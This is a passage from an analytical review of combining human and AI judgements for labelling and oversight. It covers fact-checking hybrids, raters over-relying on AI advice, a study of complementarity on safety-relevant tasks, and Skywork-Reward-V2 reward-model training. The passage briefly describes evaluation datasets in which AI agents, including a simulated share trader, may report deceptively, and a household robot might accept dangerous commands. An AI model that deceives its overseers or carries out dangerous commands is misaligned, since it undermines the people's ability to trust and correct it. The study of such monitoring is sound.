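Over-reliance also persisted in another test, which offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their sentences right. With this offer, raters without help were right on 67.1% of the sentences that the AI got wrong, compared with 61.4% without a bonus. But even with the bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much worse on those sentences than raters without help.

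### Practice removes the benefit

To collect enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence-only test with 264 people. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought hybrid accuracy to 91.3%. Hybrid accuracy was two points higher than with the unaided raters from the first round, but people who had taken part before could join the new round, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

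A final round with the same pool of raters suggests that practice mattered a lot. Single raters without help were now right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%. The table gives hybrid accuracy with majority votes:

| Round | What raters saw | Hybrid accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | No help | 89.3% |
| Middle | Search results and evidence | 91.3% |
| Final | No help | 90.3% |
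| Final | Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Final | Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Final | All of these and the AI's confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display lowered single raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practised raters could probably find good evidence themselves, so the AI's search saved them less work, but its verdict could still mislead them.

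The rounds aren't perfectly comparable. The final round had fewer ratings per sentence than the middle one, which weakens its majority vote. The more accurate raters may also have been more likely to return, so some of the apparent effect of practice could come from a change in who took part. Still, the fairest estimate of what evidence adds for experienced raters is the 0.2-point difference within the final round, not the two-point difference between earlier rounds.

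### From fact-checking to eight datasets

Fact-checking suits this approach because a web page can often settle the question. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried hybrid rating on a wider range of questions, including science problems, long documents and transcripts of AI agents that might be acting deceptively. GPT-5-mini alone was right on 68.9% of the test items and the hybrid on 69.3%, a difference far too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items.

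The researchers also showed raters the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Raters' accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. It doesn't meet the stricter definition, because raters did no worse where the AI was wrong than they had without help, but the help did little to improve their ability to catch its mistakes.

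*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reported a larger test with questions closer to the work of overseeing AI systems. In it, 416 raters made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets. They judged, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a dangerous command, whether a model's message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers excluded tasks on which AI models already did very well, so that people would have errors to correct.

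Three people judged each item without help, and their most common answer was right 62.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3% of the time. The published figures divide the items as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A perfect chooser, which picks the right answer whenever either source has it, would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

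The table also shows how much the errors overlap. If people and the AI erred independently, both would be wrong on 0.375 × 0.347, or 13% of items, but the actual figure is 22%. The correlation between their errors is

(0.220 − 0.375 × 0.347) / √(0.375 × 0.625 × 0.347 × 0.653) = 0.39

Shi and colleagues report an error correlation of 0.41 between Sonnet and a human committee on held-out items, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Under the formula for the effective number of judges, Sonnet and the committee are worth 1.42 independent judges, while Sonnet and Gemini are worth 1.25. Pairing either model with people therefore gave more independent judgments here than pairing the two models. But the average correlation between the AI judges in Kohli's panel was 0.39, so people's errors aren't always more independent than those of a well-chosen second model.

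The score of 78.0% also needs careful interpretation, because a perfect chooser benefits from lucky guesses as well as knowledge. About half the items had only two possible answers. On such questions, a coin flip would correct half of the AI's errors, so a perfect chooser between a coin and an AI that was right 65.3% of the time would score 82.7%. The gap between 65.3% and 78.0% is therefore an upper limit on what better choosing could add, not a measure of what people know that the AI doesn't.

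Some of the disagreements suggest different strengths. On one set of household tasks, people refused 48 dangerous commands that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people would have accepted. People also wrongly refused 15 harmless commands that Sonnet judged correctly, while Sonnet wrongly refused only one that people judged correctly. On reports by a simulated share trader, Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive that people judged correctly, while people made that mistake on only two that Sonnet judged correctly.

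### Help that copies the AI's errors

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a short argument for each. In the other, Gemini broke the question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about, leaving the rest to the rater. Each row of the table compares the raters with the model that supplied the help:

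| Help | People overall | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with Sonnet) | 62.5% | 76.3% | 36.7% | 78.0% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 83.6% | 20.6% | 72.4% |
| None (compared with Gemini) | 62.5% | 77.8% | 36.2% | 76.6% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 89.3% | 21.8% | 71.4% |

The figures for where the AI was right, and for a perfect chooser with help, follow from the other published rates.

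Overall accuracy hardly changed, but raters' accuracy where the AI was wrong fell from about 36% to about 21%. Gemini's subtasks raised raters' overall accuracy by two points but lowered the perfect chooser's score by about five. A developer who relied on people alone would see the subtasks as a modest success, but one who wanted people to correct the AI would be worse off.

One question was whether a simulated trader's report to its manager was deceptive. The trader had bought shares after tips from an insider, and the report mentioned the tips. The reference answer was "not deceptive", and all three unaided raters agreed. Three other raters, who saw Sonnet's arguments for both answers, all called the report deceptive, although they were less confident than the unaided raters.

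Offering alternatives rarely prevented such mistakes. In the deception dataset, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so its arguments for the wrong answer must usually have been more convincing. The subtask method also left raters little to do on some tasks. Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks for questions about cultural knowledge.

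AI help could even lead raters to make errors that the AI didn't make. Gemini correctly identified a Danish film director from clues about birth years, but the three raters saw only its subtasks, not its final answer. Each relied on a different fact that Gemini had supplied and named a different wrong director.

The study doesn't establish that help caused the changes in accuracy. On each dataset, Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies with different raters, and their records don't show random assignment. On the household tasks, for instance, 11 people rated without help and 43 rated with subtasks. But a difference in the raters' skill would probably raise or lower accuracy on all items. Instead, accuracy rose where the AI was right and fell where it was wrong, as we would expect if raters were following its advice.

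The two assistants were also weaker than the comparison models on questions about facts and culture, because the models could search the web and the assistants could not. Candidate answers lowered raters' accuracy by 26.3 points on FACTS, a dataset of questions for web search. Part of that loss must have come from poor advice that a better assistant would have avoided. On a small dataset about when to treat groups of people differently, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

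AI help can be worthwhile even when it causes over-reliance, if the assistant is right often enough. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes legal reviews in which the assistant was more accurate than unaided people on every requirement they checked. People accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and the gains from its correct advice outweighed the losses from over-reliance.

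### Choosing between people and AI

A hybrid needs a way to identify items on which people are more likely than the AI to be right. On Shi and colleagues' items, the AI would correct more human errors than people would correct AI errors, so sending randomly chosen items to people would lower accuracy. Among the items that only one of the two got right, Sonnet was right 55% of the time (15.5 out of 28.2), so a method for choosing between them must exceed 55% accuracy on those items to be useful.

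The researchers tried choosing by the AI's stated confidence, by how often its answers agreed with one another, and by several other signals. Some rules picked the more confident source, while others sent an item to people when the AI's confidence fell below a cut-off. Across 260 configurations, the hybrids averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. This average overstates the hybrids' performance, because for each configuration the researchers counted whichever rule did best on the test items.

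The results look slightly better across all the test items. Sonnet alone was right on 67.0%, and taking the answer from the source whose answers agreed more, either five AI answers or three unaided people, gave 67.9%. By my calculation from these figures, this rule was right on about 58% of the items that only one source got right, compared with 55% for always trusting Sonnet. Confidence therefore helps somewhat in choosing between the sources, but far too little to approach the perfect chooser's score.

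Much of the difference from Jain and colleagues' result probably comes from the task. On FACTS, the dataset most like theirs, a hybrid of Sonnet and unaided people was right on 86.2% of test items, compared with 81.2% for Sonnet alone. That gain is larger than any in the original fact-checking study. But Gemini alone scored 89.2%, and adding people raised its score by at most 0.4 points, so a developer using Sonnet would have gained more by switching to Gemini than by adding people.

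The confidence scores were also more useful for fact-checking. In Jain and colleagues' study, with a cut-off of 0.62, people received 47% of the AI's wrong verdicts and only 10% of its correct ones. Their scores came from about 33 runs per sentence, whereas Shi and colleagues used five answers per item, which allows only a few levels of confidence. More runs wouldn't help much when a model makes the same mistake every time. On dangerous household commands, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 items that people got right. The rule kept the AI's answer when both sources were equally sure, so it got all 39 wrong.

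This problem was concentrated in the tasks most relevant to safety. On the household commands and the two datasets about deceptive AI behaviour, about 59% of the available human corrections were missed by all three methods, the self-agreement rule and two versions of a language model that chose by reading the question. On the other five datasets, only 3% to 4% were missed by all three.

The kind of help also differed. Jain and colleagues got their best result by hiding the AI's conclusions, while both methods in the follow-up showed raters possible answers. Shi and colleagues suggest trying evidence without a verdict on their tasks, and asking raters for their own judgement before showing them any advice. It isn't obvious what would count as evidence in every case, since a quote from a web page can settle when someone was born but not whether a message was meant to deceive.

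### Training on the resulting labels

Some methods, such as *RLTHF* (2025), train a reward model on AI labels with selected human corrections. But neither Jain and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues trained a policy on the labels they collected, so we don't know whether their hybrids would reduce over-optimisation.

In the fact-checking experiments, single raters were wrong on 24.9% of sentences and the best hybrid on 8.7%. If those errors were random, by the earlier formula for randomly flipped labels, a developer would need about 4 times as many labels from single raters as with clean data, and about 1.5 times as many from the hybrid. The hybrid would need little extra human work, because six or seven ratings for 15% of the sentences average out to about one rating per sentence overall.

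But the remaining errors probably aren't random. The best hybrid got about 169 sentences wrong, and about 125 of those errors (three quarters) were confident AI verdicts that no person reviewed. If the AI consistently accepts a certain kind of false claim, better human ratings on the uncertain sentences won't correct those errors.

As with panels of AI judges, a developer could look for such patterns by auditing a random sample of the confident verdicts. The audit would need trained fact-checkers like those who produced the reference labels, because ordinary raters are wrong more often than the AI on these sentences and many of their objections would be mistaken. In a sample of 400 confident verdicts, the fact-checkers would find about 30 errors, which might be enough to show whether the AI keeps making the same kind of mistake.

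## Combining human and AI labels in training data: Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Skywork trained reward models on labels from both people and AI judges. Fewer than 20 raters worked for about nine months, and AI judges and reward models extended the raters' decisions to 26 million comparisons. In best-of-n sampling, the resulting reward models nearly always chose better answers as n grew, although n went no higher than 32. Human checking made a large difference, but the raters had a lot of AI help, so related language models influenced almost every step.

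### From 80,000 comparisons to 26 million

The researchers gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written prompts or responses in over 99% of them.

Skywork-Reward-V2 started with 80,000 comparisons from Skywork's earlier dataset. For each one, a language model generated notes describing the task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and a guideline for judging it. Human raters worked from these notes and could use search engines and AI assistants, but had to make the final decision themselves. They discarded comparisons they couldn't decide.

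Eight rounds followed, each with three steps:

1. Train a reward model on the AI judges' labels and test it on the raters' labels.
2. Search the unchecked data for comparisons like the ones the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
3. Have several AI judges label what the search finds, after showing them up to eight similar comparisons that raters have already labelled.

If the reward model gave the rater's choice a probability p of 0.5 or less, the search returned eight similar comparisons. Otherwise it returned 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four for p = 0.6 and one for p = 0.95. So AI judges labelled most of the new comparisons at the reward model's weak points. Raters guided the judges with the examples and added more labels of their own in each round.

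The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of comparisons and involved no people. In one filter, a comparison kept its existing label if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with it. Otherwise, the AI judges decided. Another filter used a separate reward model trained only on the raters' labels. It kept a comparison if this model and either the AI judges or the best first-stage model agreed with the existing label.

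| Stage | Comparisons | Who decided the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 80,000 | Raters and AI judges |
| Eight rounds | About 1 million in total | Raters, and AI judges guided by them |
| Automatic filter | About 39 million | Reward models and AI judges |
| Kept for training | 26 million | |
| Discarded | 14 million | |

An experimental version of the largest reward model also trained on discarded comparisons with their labels flipped.

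The Skywork-Reward-V2 paper says only that raters checked fewer than 500,000 comparisons. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 over nine months, which is less than 0.5% of the final training set. At the stated $0.10 to $0.70 per label, these would have cost between $8,000 and $84,000.

### What human checking added

Liu and colleagues compared several ways of treating the same data, using an earlier collection of 16 million comparisons. The table shows average scores on reward-model benchmarks, which test how often a reward model prefers the better response:

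| Treatment of the labels | Starting set | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Left as they were | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Same, with discarded labels flipped | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Same, with discarded labels flipped | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons to the starting set did not improve the reward model. But an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on only about 290,000 filtered comparisons beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

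Flipping discarded labels added four points with human guidance and almost nothing without it. This makes sense, because flipping a label helps only if the original was wrong. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 92% of the final filter's flips, but with only 60% when the filter was two of Skywork's older reward models. By the earlier formula for random flips, matching clean data would take 1.4 times as many labels at 92% agreement and 25 times as many at 60%.

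In a separate test of a single round, filtering by AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points.

Most of the benefit of human checking depended on the tools the raters had. Raters who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points, which is too small to count because the samples used in this test could differ by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them. The gain was 1.1 points when raters also had the AI-written notes, and 3.2 when they had search engines and AI assistants as well.

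The "human" labels are therefore closer to the AI-assisted ratings of the previous section than to ordinary human ratings. To save time, Liu and colleagues had AI models mark responses to objective questions as correct or incorrect before a rater looked at them. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, people relied too much on verdicts like these, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often their raters accepted a wrong one.

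This also complicates their comparison of labelling methods, which used the raters' own labels as the reference:

| Labelling method | Agreement on objective comparisons | Agreement on subjective comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

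Raters using AI tools produced the reference labels, so any AI mistake they accepted counts as correct. This probably makes unaided people seem somewhat less accurate than they were.

AI judges have also improved since the single-round test. The project added stronger models towards the end, and a panel of all its judges averaged 86.0 on seven benchmarks. The main 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained largely on labels from such judges, averaged 85.8. The panel did better on questions with a correct answer, while the reward model generally did better on preferences. A developer who repeated the ablations with current judges might find that human checking helps much less, at least on objective questions.

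### Does the reward model hold up under selection?

The best evidence on over-optimisation comes from PPE Correctness, a benchmark with 32 responses to each prompt and answers that a program can check. It covers mathematics, programming, science, general knowledge and following instructions. The reward model picks the response it rates highest out of n, and is scored on whether that response is correct. Accuracy kept rising with n for every Skywork-Reward-V2 model on every task, except the 1.7-billion-parameter model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The two largest Llama versions improved more than any other reward model tested.

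This test has the advantage that its correct answers don't depend on raters or AI judges, but it involves only light optimisation. Choosing the best of 32 corresponds to a KL distance of 2.5 nats, compared with 8.4 in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiments and far more under PPO. Eisenstein and colleagues' single reward models also improved summaries at n = 64, and serious over-optimisation appeared only under PPO. We therefore can't infer from a curve that rises up to n = 32 where it would peak.

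The test also can't show how much of the improvement comes from cleaner labels. For that, Liu and colleagues would have had to plot the same curves for reward models trained on unfiltered labels, or on labels from AI judges alone. The nearest comparison is on another benchmark, RMB, which has its own best-of-n section:

| Judge or reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork's previous 8-billion model | 60.5% | 56.8% |
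| GPT-4o as a judge | 63.9% | 68.2% |
| New 8-billion model | 82.3% | 82.8% |
| New 8-billion model, with flipped labels added | 86.2% | 86.6% |

The first and third rows use same-size models from the Llama family, so the training data probably explains most of the gap. But the new data was both cleaner and far more plentiful, so the gap doesn't show the effect of label correction alone. The last two rows are more informative about that effect because the final model differs mainly in the added comparisons. RMB's reference labels began as GPT-4 ratings, which people then checked, so they are less independent than the answers in PPE Correctness.

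The researchers also trained policies by reinforcement learning. The scores below are averages over four benchmarks of chat and instruction following:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| With the previous 8-billion reward model | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| With the new 8-billion reward model | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Training against the older reward model left the Llama policy worse than it was after supervised fine-tuning alone, while training against the new one improved it by nearly eight points. The drop could be over-optimisation, and if so, the new labels prevented it at this level of training. But the scores come only from the end of training, and the benchmarks rely on AI judges. Longer training against the new reward model could still have lowered quality.

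### What benchmark accuracy says about over-optimisation

A reward model with high benchmark accuracy ranks ordinary responses well. But over-optimisation depends on how the model scores the unusual responses that a search finds, and these may be too rare to affect the benchmark result.

In the three-response example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the reward model overrates only a rare bad response. In a benchmark made of pairs of different responses sampled from the example's policy, that response would appear in about 7.5% of pairs. The reward model would be right on the other 92.5%, even though using it for best-of-100 selection gives worse answers than no selection.

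Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on one benchmark doesn't reliably predict accuracy on others, let alone behaviour under optimisation. Across 31 open reward models, as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on other benchmarks didn't consistently improve. Sixteen of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data, so some of the gains may have come from fitting that benchmark.

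Benchmarks that target a known weakness are more useful here. RM-Bench includes hard cases in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. Skywork's previous 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly in 49.3% of them, no better than guessing, and the new one in 86.5%. A policy should therefore gain much less from attractive formatting under the new model, although the benchmark covers only the styles its designers thought of. The older models shared the error of favouring style, so an ensemble of them would have had trouble correcting it, whereas better labels could.

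### Where AI judges are weak

AI judges are least reliable on questions without a verifiable answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 comparisons in which a researcher was highly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

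Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most others were close to chance. Because there were so few comparisons, each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they are among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

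The models' mistakes weren't all random. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 comparisons between proposals written for different prompts. Its overall accuracy was 60%, so it must have been right on only about 23% of the 18 comparisons between proposals for the same prompt. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the prompt, despite instructions not to. Removing the prompt raised accuracy on these comparisons by 17 points.

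The bias may not matter much for ordinary training data, where a response should usually answer the prompt. A finding more relevant to Skywork's method is that showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Skywork's judges benefited from human-labelled examples, but about three quarters of its comparisons were objective, so examples may be less helpful where the judge has to work out what people value.

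*TASTE* probably doesn't measure anyone's best judgement. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Effort matters, since Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting. On a related task, Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) reports that small changes to the evaluation can produce very different verdicts.

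Models do far better at research tasks with measurable results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models and human experts design successive experiments on eight AI research problems, and the same coding agent carried out the models' plans. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best expert attempts with less than half the computing. The weakness models showed in *TASTE* therefore seems to be in predicting human judgement when nothing else can settle the question, which is also where developers most need reward models.

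### Labels, reward models and policies from the same families

Skywork's judges included GPT-4o, Claude and several Llama and Qwen models. The reward models and the policies in the reinforcement-learning test started from smaller Llama and Qwen models. Raters could consult GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

Some of this overlap could be harmless, but AI judges from different companies already make many of the same errors, and they tend to accept answers from models similar to themselves. If a Llama judge accepts a mistake that Llama models often make, a reward model built on Llama may learn to accept it easily, and a Llama policy is likely to produce it. The policy runs can't show whether this happened. The Llama reward model gave better results than a Qwen one for both policies, but it was also twice as large.

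Skywork's filter has some protection against this, because one of its two reward models learned only from the raters' labels. People agreed with 84% of the labels that model kept on its own, and with 86% when the researchers added the other reward model. Combining Skywork's two older reward models gave 71% agreement, no better than the stronger one alone.

If the remaining 14% rate held for the whole training set, people would disagree with about 3.6 million of the 26 million labels. Some of those disagreements would be matters of taste. But the filter keeps a label because models agree with it, so the real mistakes that remain are mostly ones the models share. As in hybrid rating, nobody reviews them. CleanRM, by contrast, uses its trusted labels to estimate how often its other labels are wrong.

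An expert audit of the kept labels, like the one suggested for hybrid rating, could reveal such mistakes. To test whether they cause over-optimisation, a developer would also need to train policies against three reward models, one based on human labels, one on AI labels and one on a mixture. The same experts, or a program if the answers can be checked automatically, would then measure the policies' quality at increasing KL distances. Liu and colleagues trained policies only against their finished reward models and older ones, so their results don't separate the effects of human and AI labels on the policy.
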